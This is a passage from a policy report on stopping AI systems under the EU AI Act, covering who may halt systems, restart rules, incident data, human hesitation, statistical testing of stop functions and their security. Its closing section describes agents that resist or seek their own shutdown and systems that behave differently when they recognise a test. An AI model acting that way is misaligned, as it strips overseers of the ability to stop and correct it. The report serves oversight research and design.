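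Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some may have stops that aren't documented, and some documented stops may not work. Khan's results are a reason to doubt the documented stops in particular. The products may also have changed during 2026. The all-or-nothing option matters for Article 14 because an overseer will hesitate to halt one recruitment agent if that means shutting down payroll and customer service too.

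### What the AI Kill Switch Act would preserve

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a developer to act after a serious AI incident. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and telemetry (the technical data recorded while it runs), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then verify this, for example through an audit or inspection. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

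Preserving the weights would let investigators run the same model again after the developer had replaced it. To understand everything our recruitment agent did, investigators would need more than the weights and telemetry. They would also need the supermarket's instructions to the agent, the mail service's records and the calendar entries, which the model developer may not have. A preservation duty for agents should cover whoever holds records of the agents' actions.

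The bill would not apply to the supermarket anyway, because it covers only companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them, and only systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power. The incidents it covers include those that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and interference with a lawful shutdown.

When drafting the rules, the Secretary would have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a requirement that developers be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. Moving operations this way comes closer to a safe state than the four shutdown measures do.

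## Who may or must stop the system, and do they?

Under the AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to halt it, the deployer must suspend its use in some cases, the provider must correct or disable a faulty product, and a national authority can order the provider or deployer to act. Only the overseer is entitled to the built-in stop. The Act does not say when a stopped system may run again. In practice, people who have a stop often do not use it.

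### What each party can do

| Party | Trigger | Timing | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer (Article 14(4)(e)) | None stated | None stated | The running system |
| Deployer (Article 26(5)) | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | No deadline for suspending, but the deployer must report "without undue delay" | The deployer's own use |
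| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Immediately | The product, if correcting it is not enough |
| Market surveillance authority (Articles 79 to 83) | A risk, or a formal defect such as a missing CE marking | For a breach that poses a risk, the company gets at most 15 working days to correct it | Sales and, through a recall, use |

Suppose the recruiter in our earlier example notices that the ranking program puts nearly every applicant over fifty near the bottom. He can press stop, but the Act does not oblige him to. The supermarket, as deployer, must suspend use of the system once it has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That threshold is low and doesn't require proof. The supermarket must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

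The deployer's duty covers risks that arise when it follows the instructions. If the supermarket had used the program for something the instructions rule out, it would already be in breach and would have to stop that use anyway. Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions the deployer uses to monitor the system, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find the risks.

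The provider's duty has a different trigger. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the system complies but is still dangerous, Article 20 requires the provider to investigate the causes and inform the authority, but not to stop the system.

Withdrawing a system is a weaker measure than recalling it. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall can include "disabling the use" of systems that deployers already have. Withdrawing the ranking program would therefore keep it from new customers but leave it running at the supermarket.

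The authority's main procedure is in Article 79. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, with no deadline for finishing the evaluation. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period. The European Commission's *Article 79* page gives this period as at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter limit. In 15 working days, the ranking program could send 7,200 rejection letters, at 60 an hour for eight hours a day. If the company does not follow the order, the authority can restrict or recall the system itself.

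Article 80 has a similar procedure for systems that the provider has classed as not high-risk, and Article 81 deals with disputes between member states over a national measure. Article 82 lets the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, and Article 83 covers formal defects such as missing documentation.

Article 26 also contains a rule on stopping that is much clearer than the general duty to suspend about who decides, how fast the use must end and what happens to the data. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect generally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and can be reviewed by a court. They must request it within 48 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data linked to it.

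These powers start at different times. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The deployer's duties do not begin until the stop requirement does, in December 2027 or August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The site gives the same dates for the provider's duty to correct. Until the stop requirement applies, an authority can investigate a risky recruitment program but cannot find it in breach of that requirement.

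### No authority can press the button

None of these provisions lets an authority use the built-in stop, and Perez notes that Articles 82 and 83 do not mention it. An authority can act on a running system only indirectly, by requiring someone to recall it or take other corrective measures. Because the Act's term "operator" includes deployers, the order could go to the supermarket, whose staff would then have to halt the program.

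There are good reasons for this arrangement. An official in another city does not know whether the benefits system is about to pay ten thousand households, and a government switch connected to every high-risk system would attract hackers. But how quickly an order stops a system depends on the procedure behind it. Perez describes the Act's rules as a chain of notifications, in which each company tells the next what it has found or done, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The reporting deadlines for serious incidents run from two to fifteen days.

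Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop to bring the system to a safe state, but the wording on suspension, disabling and recall does not repeat this, so a system may also be shut down without reaching one. A provider that hosts the benefits software could disable it remotely on the 28th of the month and say that Article 20 required immediate action. The provider should ask the welfare office to use the built-in stop and start the fallback, unless the office fails to respond or the system is too dangerous to leave running in the meantime.

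A company that becomes the provider by changing a system's purpose, like the supermarket with the office assistant in the earlier example, may lack the technical means to stop it. The original provider must then give the new one "reasonably expected technical access", but Perez observes that the Act requires this help mainly for proving compliance. The contract between them should therefore cover help with stopping the system, including at weekends.

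Few other countries have gone further. Perez surveyed forty instruments, seven of them binding. Only three of the binding ones provide for stopping an AI system in operation: the AI Act, a South Korean law on intelligent information services, and Vietnam's AI law. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible. Vietnam's authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

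The other four instruments mostly target a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The survey is not a complete count of the laws that can stop an AI system. Perez left out sectoral laws, such as the vehicle codes under which regulators have taken robotaxis off the road, and thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots.

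### When may the system run again?

The AI Act has no rules on who may approve restarting a system after a stop, what evidence they need, or whether the person who pressed stop has a say. The deployer's duty to suspend does limit restarts, because the supermarket must keep the program suspended as long as it has reason to consider that the program presents a risk. It would breach that duty if it switched the program back on because applications were piling up, when nobody had found out why older applicants ranked so low.

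Aviation handles this better. The US Federal Aviation Administration lifted its ban on the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, twenty months after the grounding. Perez explains that it first specified the corrections every aircraft needed "before further flight". The return followed a software change, new training and a regulatory review. When the agency grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, airlines had to modify the battery system before the aircraft could fly again. Neither order set a return date or required the accident investigation to be complete.

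A deployer could adopt similar rules in advance. The supermarket might require the provider to explain the fault and test the corrected program on the applications that went wrong. It might also require someone other than the manager responsible for filling vacancies to approve the restart. The program could then handle a tenth of the applications for a week while the recruiter checked the results by hand. If the cause remained unknown, the supermarket could still restart the program for tasks that the fault cannot affect, such as checking whether a form is complete.

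The rules should also cover false alarms. If the recruiter stops the program over a misread chart, he should be able to restart it the same morning once a colleague confirms the mistake. Otherwise he may hesitate to stop it next time.

### What stopped AI in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm and near harm, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Of these, 187 were excluded because the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Perez settled disagreements between the models using rules he had set beforehand and his own judgement.

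In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counted only interruptions, not withdrawals after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

The remaining 241 incidents ended in these ways:

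| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private body | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez also asked what would have been needed in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but he judged that technical capacity was missing in 126 cases and legal or institutional authority in 506. Courts in the United States, for instance, kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, for years after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether to do so.

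The proportions vary greatly with the type of harm. Authority was missing in 92% of the 139 cases of economic harm but in only 20% of the 64 cases of physical harm. Among systems that acted with little supervision, such as robots and automated cars, authority was missing in 14% of cases and the technical means were missing in the rest. If these figures are right, a duty to suspend matters most for software like our ranking program, and a built-in stop for machines and agents.

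The split between authority and technology depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Excluding those 331 would reduce the legal share from 80% to 58%, and counting them as technical gaps would reduce it to 28%. Deepfakes are also mostly irrelevant to Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems.

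The line between an unused stop and a missing one is also uncertain. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to, a coder could reasonably choose either category. The two models' labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents, compared with 80% for what had stopped the system. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the labels matched and changed five.

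The 80% figure is more robust, and Perez's checks put it between 80% and 86%. But it covers only reported incidents. If an overseer stops a program before it hurts anyone, the case will seldom reach a database of harm. The share of dangerous faults that somebody stops in time could therefore be much higher than 20%.

### Why people leave a stop unused

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, who draws on press reports, people passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

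Indifference explains only part of this. Two passers-by pulled at him briefly before moving on, so they saw he was in trouble, but neither pressed the button. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use it. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may well have helped, but the death had also been in the news, and two accidents at one station are too few to tell how much either contributed.

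Trained professionals also fail to stop when they should. An aircraft that is too fast, too high or badly aligned shortly before landing is on an "unstable approach", and the crew is supposed to abandon the landing and try again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report, which found that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

Unlike the people at the escalator, these pilots know the procedure and have practised it. But most unstable approaches probably end in a normal landing, so crews learn that continuing works. Going around also takes time, uses fuel and carries some risk. The recruiter could learn the same lesson. If he has ignored ten odd-looking rankings without bad results, he will be slower to stop the program at the eleventh.

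These observations of people at work or commuting were not controlled experiments, so they do not separate the effect of training from that of habit or time pressure. But they do suggest that a provider should not assume people will use a stop just because it is there. A drill in which the recruiter halts the program would prepare him better than a paragraph in the manual.

### How many people should be able to stop it?

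When more people can stop a system, one of them may do so sooner, but people will also stop it more often without good reason. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Perez reports that the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

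Wide access looks worthwhile for the ranking program. If forty store managers can pause it and each does so needlessly once every two years, there will be 20 needless pauses a year. Applicants lose very little if each pause lasts an hour. If a manager notices the age discrimination one working week before the recruiter would have, the pause prevents 60 × 40 = 2,400 letters. Wide access would look less worthwhile for the AI in the gas network, where even a careful handover to conventional regulators has drawbacks and forty untrained people could trigger it.

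Letting many people stop a system is safer when the stop is gentler. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that slowed the steps gradually for ordinary halts. An AI provider could let many people delay outgoing letters for an hour and reserve the full halt for the overseer. California's refineries instead divide the power by role. Under rules introduced after a 2012 refinery fire, any employee can recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and the operator in charge of the unit can order one.

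Applicants should probably not be able to stop the program, since a rejected applicant could hold up everyone else. But they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Under the Act, people can complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. The supermarket could go further and have the recruiter check the program whenever, say, three applicants in a week raise the same concern.

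London's railway byelaws punish anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Software, unlike an escalator, can record who pressed stop and why, so the supermarket can deal with a prankster without discouraging the other managers. It should not penalise someone who stopped the program in good faith but was wrong.

Authorities can also order stops that are unjustified. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous to the one that had failed, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Perez writes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The evaluation required by Article 79 gives some protection against such blanket orders, but it makes stopping a system slower.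 The Act has no rule on who pays for the losses if a stop proves unjustified.

### Human and automatic triggers

A computer can act as soon as a threshold is crossed, without the hesitation or boredom that can delay a person. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and only then call a person. Some aircraft have software that can take control from the crew to keep the plane within safe limits. The aviation industry has also responded to the low rate of go-arounds with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. For AI agents, Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened.

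However, automatic intervention can itself be dangerous. Flight-control software that acted without the pilots' command contributed to both fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. An automatic trigger also responds only to what its designers chose to measure, whereas a recruiter may notice a problem nobody anticipated.

Statistics can help with a slow harm such as age discrimination. Suppose the ranking program handles 480 applications a day, 96 of them from people over fifty. If age made no difference, about 48 of these should land in the top half. Chance alone would make this number vary, with a standard deviation of roughly:

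√(96 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.9

An alarm set three standard deviations below the average would go off at 33 or fewer. If age made no difference, that would happen by chance less than once in 700 working days. The alarm would go off on the first day if the program put nearly all older applicants near the bottom.

The alarm would not prove discrimination, because older applicants might have applied for different jobs that day. It should therefore hold the letters and alert the recruiter, who can check the applications and decide whether to stop the program. The alarm would also have legal consequences, because once the supermarket has written down that 33 is a warning sign, it can hardly claim at 12 that it had no "reason to consider" a risk.

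Automatic triggers can supplement the human stop but not replace it, because Article 14(4)(e), as reproduced by the European Commission, gives people the ability to interrupt the system. Automatic triggers make most sense where harm is fast and measurable and stopping causes little disruption.

### Does the overseer just take the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that it protects companies more than the public. Ben Green studied 41 oversight policies and concluded, in Perez's summary, that they make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot actually perform. Overseers tend to accept a machine's mistakes, override its correct outputs, and lose concentration when nothing happens for weeks. If something then goes wrong, the person at the button is easy to blame. Legal scholars call someone who takes the blame without having had real control a "liability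 sponge".

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often introduce AI because they expect it to do better than human experts, but then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes.

The AI Act places the duty to suspend use of the system on the deployer, not on the overseer personally. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer can still blame the recruiter internally, but the recruiter can cite this requirement in his defence if he was never trained or was not allowed to act.

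Sterz and colleagues offer a more precise test. In their view, an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the recruiter's stop really halts the program, and his managers do not routinely reverse his decisions.
- **Epistemic access:** he can see enough to recognise a problem and knows what stopping will do.
- **Self-control:** he can stay attentive and carry out his decision, which is hard if the work is very dull.
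- **Fitting intentions:** he wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. On this account, it is a mistake to blame a recruiter who had no working button or could not see the age pattern, and the criticism applies only to badly arranged oversight.

Training, authority and clear thresholds can supply much of what is missing. Authority is the easiest to provide, because the supermarket only has to put in writing that the recruiter may stop the program without asking anyone. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators caught errors by automated systems, but they also report that training operators and showing them how confident the system is have had inconsistent benefits.

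The go-around figures are the strongest reason to doubt that these measures are enough. Airline pilots have extensive training, the authority to break off a landing and a clear rule on when to do it, yet they rarely do. The remaining problem may be the fourth condition, which Article 26 does not address. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a reason to let the program run. The supermarket could remove that incentive and review every case where a reading crossed the threshold and nobody pressed stop, even if no harm followed. If the review shows staff had good reasons to carry on, the threshold is probably too strict and should change.

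Blame should then depend on who could stop the program. If the recruiter saw a clear warning and could have stopped the program but chose not to, it is fair to hold him partly responsible. If he had to call head office for permission and nobody answered until Monday, head office is responsible for the letters that went out over the weekend.

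## How can a provider show that the stop works?

If the company that sells the ranking program presses the stop button once and the program halts, the company knows only that the stop worked that time. Article 14(4)(e) also requires the stop to work when the recruiter needs it. The company has to gather most of the evidence itself. For hiring software and most other Annex III systems, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body.

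### What the Act requires on paper

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider prepares a technical file for the authorities. Annex IV requires this file to include an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed in accordance with Article 14". The only measures it specifically mentions are those that help deployers interpret the output. A provider could therefore write that the recruiter can halt the program from the settings page and say little else about the stop. The file must also contain dated and signed test reports, but Annex IV does not require any of them to cover the stop.

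Under Article 13(3)(d), the instructions for use given to the deployer must describe the oversight measures. The recruiter should at least be able to learn from them where the stop button is. The Act does not expressly require the instructions to cover how long a halt takes, what happens to letters in the queue, or how to restart the program.

Article 9 is more demanding because it requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale and ensure that they meet all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 14. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, therefore treats human oversight as a risk control that a provider must implement and verify.

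Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose beforehand. One company might require the system to halt within ten seconds in 999 of 1,000 attempts, while another might accept a halt within an hour in nine of ten. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act gives no numeric limits for harms such as discrimination. Some freedom makes sense because a gas network and a hiring program need different thresholds, but an authority can only judge a threshold if the provider has recorded the reason for it.

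### What the standards add

The European standard on human oversight is now part 3 of the prEN 18229 series, prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, VDE still expected part 1 to cover human oversight together with logging and transparency, but according to the online catalogue of iTeh Standards, part 1 now covers only logging. Part 3 appears to be still a draft as of early December 2026, so following it does not yet create a presumption that a system complies.

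DIN's published table of contents for part 3 has headings on the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and systems where people cannot technically intervene in real time. A standard for a stop should cover these subjects. However, the clause on moving to a safe state is about a page long at most, and no heading mentions restarting.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". The words "or lead to" exclude a state that only looks safe for a while, like the casting on the leaking suction cup. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because almost any halt of a benefits system has some unwanted consequence and the definition, unlike the one in IEC 61508, makes no allowance for acceptable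 risk.

TS 8200 is more useful on testing. A system is controllable if it can show its state to the person in control and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A control page that only displays "command sent" fails the first condition. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so a provider should not record a trial as a success when nobody can tell whether the program stopped. TS 8200 also has a clause on verification and validation, and its annexes include sample reports that a provider could adapt. The specification is voluntary, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

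Functional safety standards have only begun to cover AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how well engineers can verify it. If the AI plays no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, the risk reduction concepts of existing safety standards apply, however opaque the AI is. If the AI does play a part and engineers cannot establish the necessary properties, the report identifies no adequate method for reducing the risk. This is a strong practical reason to keep AI out of the stop function. The provider can then test a switch and a few permissions with established methods, without having to prove anything about a neural network.

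ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part will contain requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft guide to human oversight numbered DIS 42105, was open for comment until 16 February. SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a European draft from May, covers risk management under the Act.

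### A specification that somebody can test

Until the standards are ready, the provider has to write its own specification. "The system halts safely" is no use to a tester, because two people could watch the same halt and disagree about whether it passed. For a ranking program that sends 60 letters an hour and holds each for an hour, a testable version might look like this:

| Question | Requirement | Test |
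|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger the stop? | The recruiter and his deputy, from a control page that runs separately from the program | Both try it, and so does someone without permission |
| How long may it take? | No new scores after 10 seconds, no letters leaving after 60 | Measure from the click to the last entry in the mail server's log |
| What is the end state? | The program has no access to applications, unfinished cases are back in the queue, and people can still apply | Compare the database before and after, and submit a new application |
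| What must survive? | Inputs, scores, program version and log for every case | Reconstruct ten random decisions from the saved records |
| What happens under overload? | The same time limits with ten times the usual number of applications | Fill the queue, then press stop |
| What if the connection fails? | Permissions expire within 10 minutes, and the page shows "unknown" until then | Cut the connection before, during and after the click |
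| When may it restart? | Only after one person lifts the stop and another starts the program | Reboot every server and check that the program stays off |

The time limit has to run from the click, not from when the program receives the command. Otherwise a command could wait twenty minutes behind thousands of applications and the halt would still pass the test. The limit depends on how quickly harm occurs. For the letters, 60 seconds is ample because of the one-hour hold. In the gas network, the AI and the fallback together have to keep the pressure within limits throughout the ten-minute handover, so the tester must start some trials with the pressure just below the monitor's 78% threshold.

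The tester should also test whether the system can override the stop. Recital 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. After pressing stop, the tester could have the program try to request a new password, restart itself and send a letter, and check that each attempt fails.

A stop that passes in the provider's laboratory may still fail at the supermarket, which has its own mail server and network. AESIA expects deployers to run acceptance tests before they use a system. The supermarket should repeat at least the tests with a full queue and a broken connection, because their results depend most on its own equipment.

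### How safety engineers rate a stop function

Safety engineers measure a rarely needed protective function by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. A function at level 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a function at level 4 fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. For functions that operate often or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. ISO 13849, a machinery standard, uses the same measure, but its performance levels, which run from a to e, also depend on the structure of the circuit and how well the equipment detects its own faults.

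The probability depends on how often somebody tests the function. Suppose a software update silently breaks the ranking program's stop once every five years on average, which is 0.2 times a year. With one test a year, a break stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance of finding the stop broken at any given moment is roughly:

0.2 × ½ = 0.1, or 10%

Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.8% and weekly tests to about 0.2%, provided each test finds the fault and someone repairs it immediately. Testing after every update would be better still, because updates break the stop in this example.

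A second stop also helps if it is independent of the first. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together once in 10,000. But suppose 10% of each stop's failures come from a shared cause, such as a login service that both rely on. The chance that both fail is then about:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

That is about once in 900 demands, roughly eleven times as often as first calculated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The provider can make it less likely by using two different kinds of stop, for instance a button on the control page and a switch at the network firewall with its own login.

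These calculations work best for parts that break at random, such as relays. Software does not wear out, but a programming error in the stop may have no effect for years and then cause a failure whenever a particular situation occurs. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for how engineers design, review and change safety software, and a low failure rate alone is not enough to claim a safety integrity level.

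### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the company tries the stop 300 times and it works every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the stop fails in no more than about 1% of attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials do not show that. For other numbers of trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate.

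Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

| Claim: the stop fails at most | Minimum for | Trials needed, all successful | Time at ten minutes each, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 | Level 1 | 29 | 5 hours |
| Once in 100 | Level 2 | 299 | 2 days |
| Once in 1,000 | Level 3 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| Once in 10,000 | Level 4 | 29,956 | 7 months |

If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The company would need 473 trials with only one failure to support the 1% claim. It has to set the number of trials and the pass mark in advance, because a company that keeps testing until it gets 299 successes in a row will eventually get them even with a mediocre stop. If it repairs the fault, the earlier successes become weaker evidence, because they came from a different version of the stop.

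If the company also times these trials, then after 299 of them it can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops take no longer than the slowest one it measured. The average time is much less informative because it can hide a few very slow stops.

All this assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will need the stop. Suppose the stop always fails when more than 5,000 applications are waiting, which happens 1% of the time. A tester who runs all 300 trials when the queue is short will see 300 successes. But the recruiter is most likely to press stop when something is already going wrong, perhaps because the program has got stuck and the queue is growing. If half of all real stops happen with a queue that long, the stop will fail half the times it is used.

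Repeating the same click in the same situation adds very little evidence, because software will usually do the same thing again. The provider should therefore vary the load, the connection, the stage of the work and the person pressing the button. If it spreads 300 trials evenly over five conditions, each gets 60, and 60 successes only show that the failure rate in that condition is below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below about 1% in every condition takes about 1,500 successful trials, 300 in each. These estimates also don't hold if an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem that researchers study in systems that resist shutdown.

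Software providers can quickly run many trials on copies of the system without affecting real applicants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text treats simulation and physical testing as complementary, and calls for engineers to check the simulation before relying on it. In one of its examples, engineers repeat a final on-site test of a safety stopping function several times to show statistically that the relevant values stay within a preset limit. The welfare office could run thousands of halts on a copy of the benefits system and a few on the real one, early in the month when little can go wrong.

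Trials alone will rarely support a claim that the stop fails only once in 10,000 uses. To make that claim, a provider also needs a stop simple enough for engineers to check every path through it, tests in which they deliberately break its parts, and preferably a second, independent stop. Records from customers add evidence over time. If the stop is separate from the AI, much of this evidence remains valid when the provider updates the model, though it still needs to run a few trials with the new version.

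### Why the stop needs its own protection

The figures so far apply to accidental faults. An attacker can deliberately make the stop fail when it is needed most, and no number of successful trials rules that out.

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to try to gain this kind of control. They got into a computer that engineers used to program the Saudi plant's safety controllers and tried to install their own code. A check between the controllers' redundant processors then failed, which caused the shutdown that exposed the malware. If the check had passed, the plant could have kept running normally while the attackers could disable its automatic protection or trigger shutdowns whenever they liked.

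The safety controllers were separate from the ordinary control system, but the attackers could still reach them over the network. Staff had reportedly left the controllers' physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. A test of the shutdown function the week before the attack would probably have succeeded.

For the ranking program, pressing the stop and changing its settings should require separate permissions. The recruiter needs to be able to press it easily. Changing who may press it, how long permissions last or which services it covers should require a second person and a separate account, and every change should trigger an alert and a new test. Neither the AI nor the account that installs its updates should be able to make these changes. The company also has to prevent attackers from using the stop, since halting the benefits system on the 28th of the month can do great harm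 even when the stop works as designed.

### Checklists and tests with real overseers

A stop button can pass every technical test and still fail in use if the recruiter does not notice the problem or cannot find the button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper by two researchers and an official of the German Federal Office for Information Security, compares two ways of checking whether human oversight works. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as "There is a stop button" and a question about whether the overseer is trained. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and record whether they detect faulty outputs and intervene when necessary.

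Checklists take little effort and catch a provider that has forgotten the stop altogether. But an auditor could tick the item for the agent frameworks that Khan tested, even though a cancelled action could still take effect in them. The paper also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the provider later justifies it as the best possible option.

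Tests with people give better evidence, but they require expertise in psychology and experimental methods, and results from a supermarket may not apply to a hospital. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for instance after an update or a change of staff. The paper suggests that an auditor start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are not clear enough.

For the ranking program, such an experiment could be fairly small. Forty recruiters would each spend a week supervising a copy of the program as it ranks invented applications. At an unannounced time, the program would start ranking older applicants near the bottom, and the researchers would record who stops it within two days. Another forty would supervise a copy without this fault, to show how often people stop the program without good reason. Participants will probably be more alert than at work, because they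 know they are being watched. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode" that tests whether users trust the system too much. The supermarket could use this mode to repeat the exercise during ordinary weeks, as long as no planted error affects a real applicant.

Suppose 34 of the 40 stop the faulty program in time. That is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%. If the technical stop works in 99.9% of attempts, the recruiter and the stop together succeed in:

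0.85 × 0.999 ≈ 85% of cases

Improving the technical stop to 99.99% would make almost no difference. The company would do better to show the age pattern on the recruiter's screen or add an automatic alarm, then repeat the experiment. A small company may not be able to afford such an experiment for every customer, but it could run one good study of its control page and give each new customer a short drill. An authority that receives only a ticked checklist should at least ask how many people have ever used the button and how long they took.

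## Does the rule solve the problem of systems that resist shutdown?

The tests in the previous section check for a broken stop button. A capable AI agent may act against a working one because it would do better at its task if it kept running. Researchers call the challenge of designing agents that don't do this the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) divides it into three conditions: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks the shutdown mechanism nor forces its use, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. The last condition rules out an agent that never does anything.

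Article 14(4)(e) directly covers only people's ability to turn the system off. It does not mention systems that influence whether anyone stops them.

### Why an agent might avoid its own shutdown, or cause it

Suppose the supermarket's recruitment agent has to fill a cashier's job by Friday. If the recruiter stops it on Wednesday, the job stays open. An agent that picks the plan most likely to fill the job will therefore favour plans in which nobody stops it, even if it has no fear of death and nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

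The same reasoning can lead an agent to favour being shut down. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. If the provider penalises our agent for every bad invitation during training, and the agent is making many mistakes, it may score better by being switched off than by carrying on. A needless stop can also do harm, as in the benefits example.

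Other goals may outweigh this pressure. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have many goals, some of which, such as respecting people's wishes, count against resisting a stop. If the provider has trained the agent both to fill vacancies and to follow the recruiter's instructions, its behaviour depends on how much weight training gave to each goal.

### The Off-Switch Game

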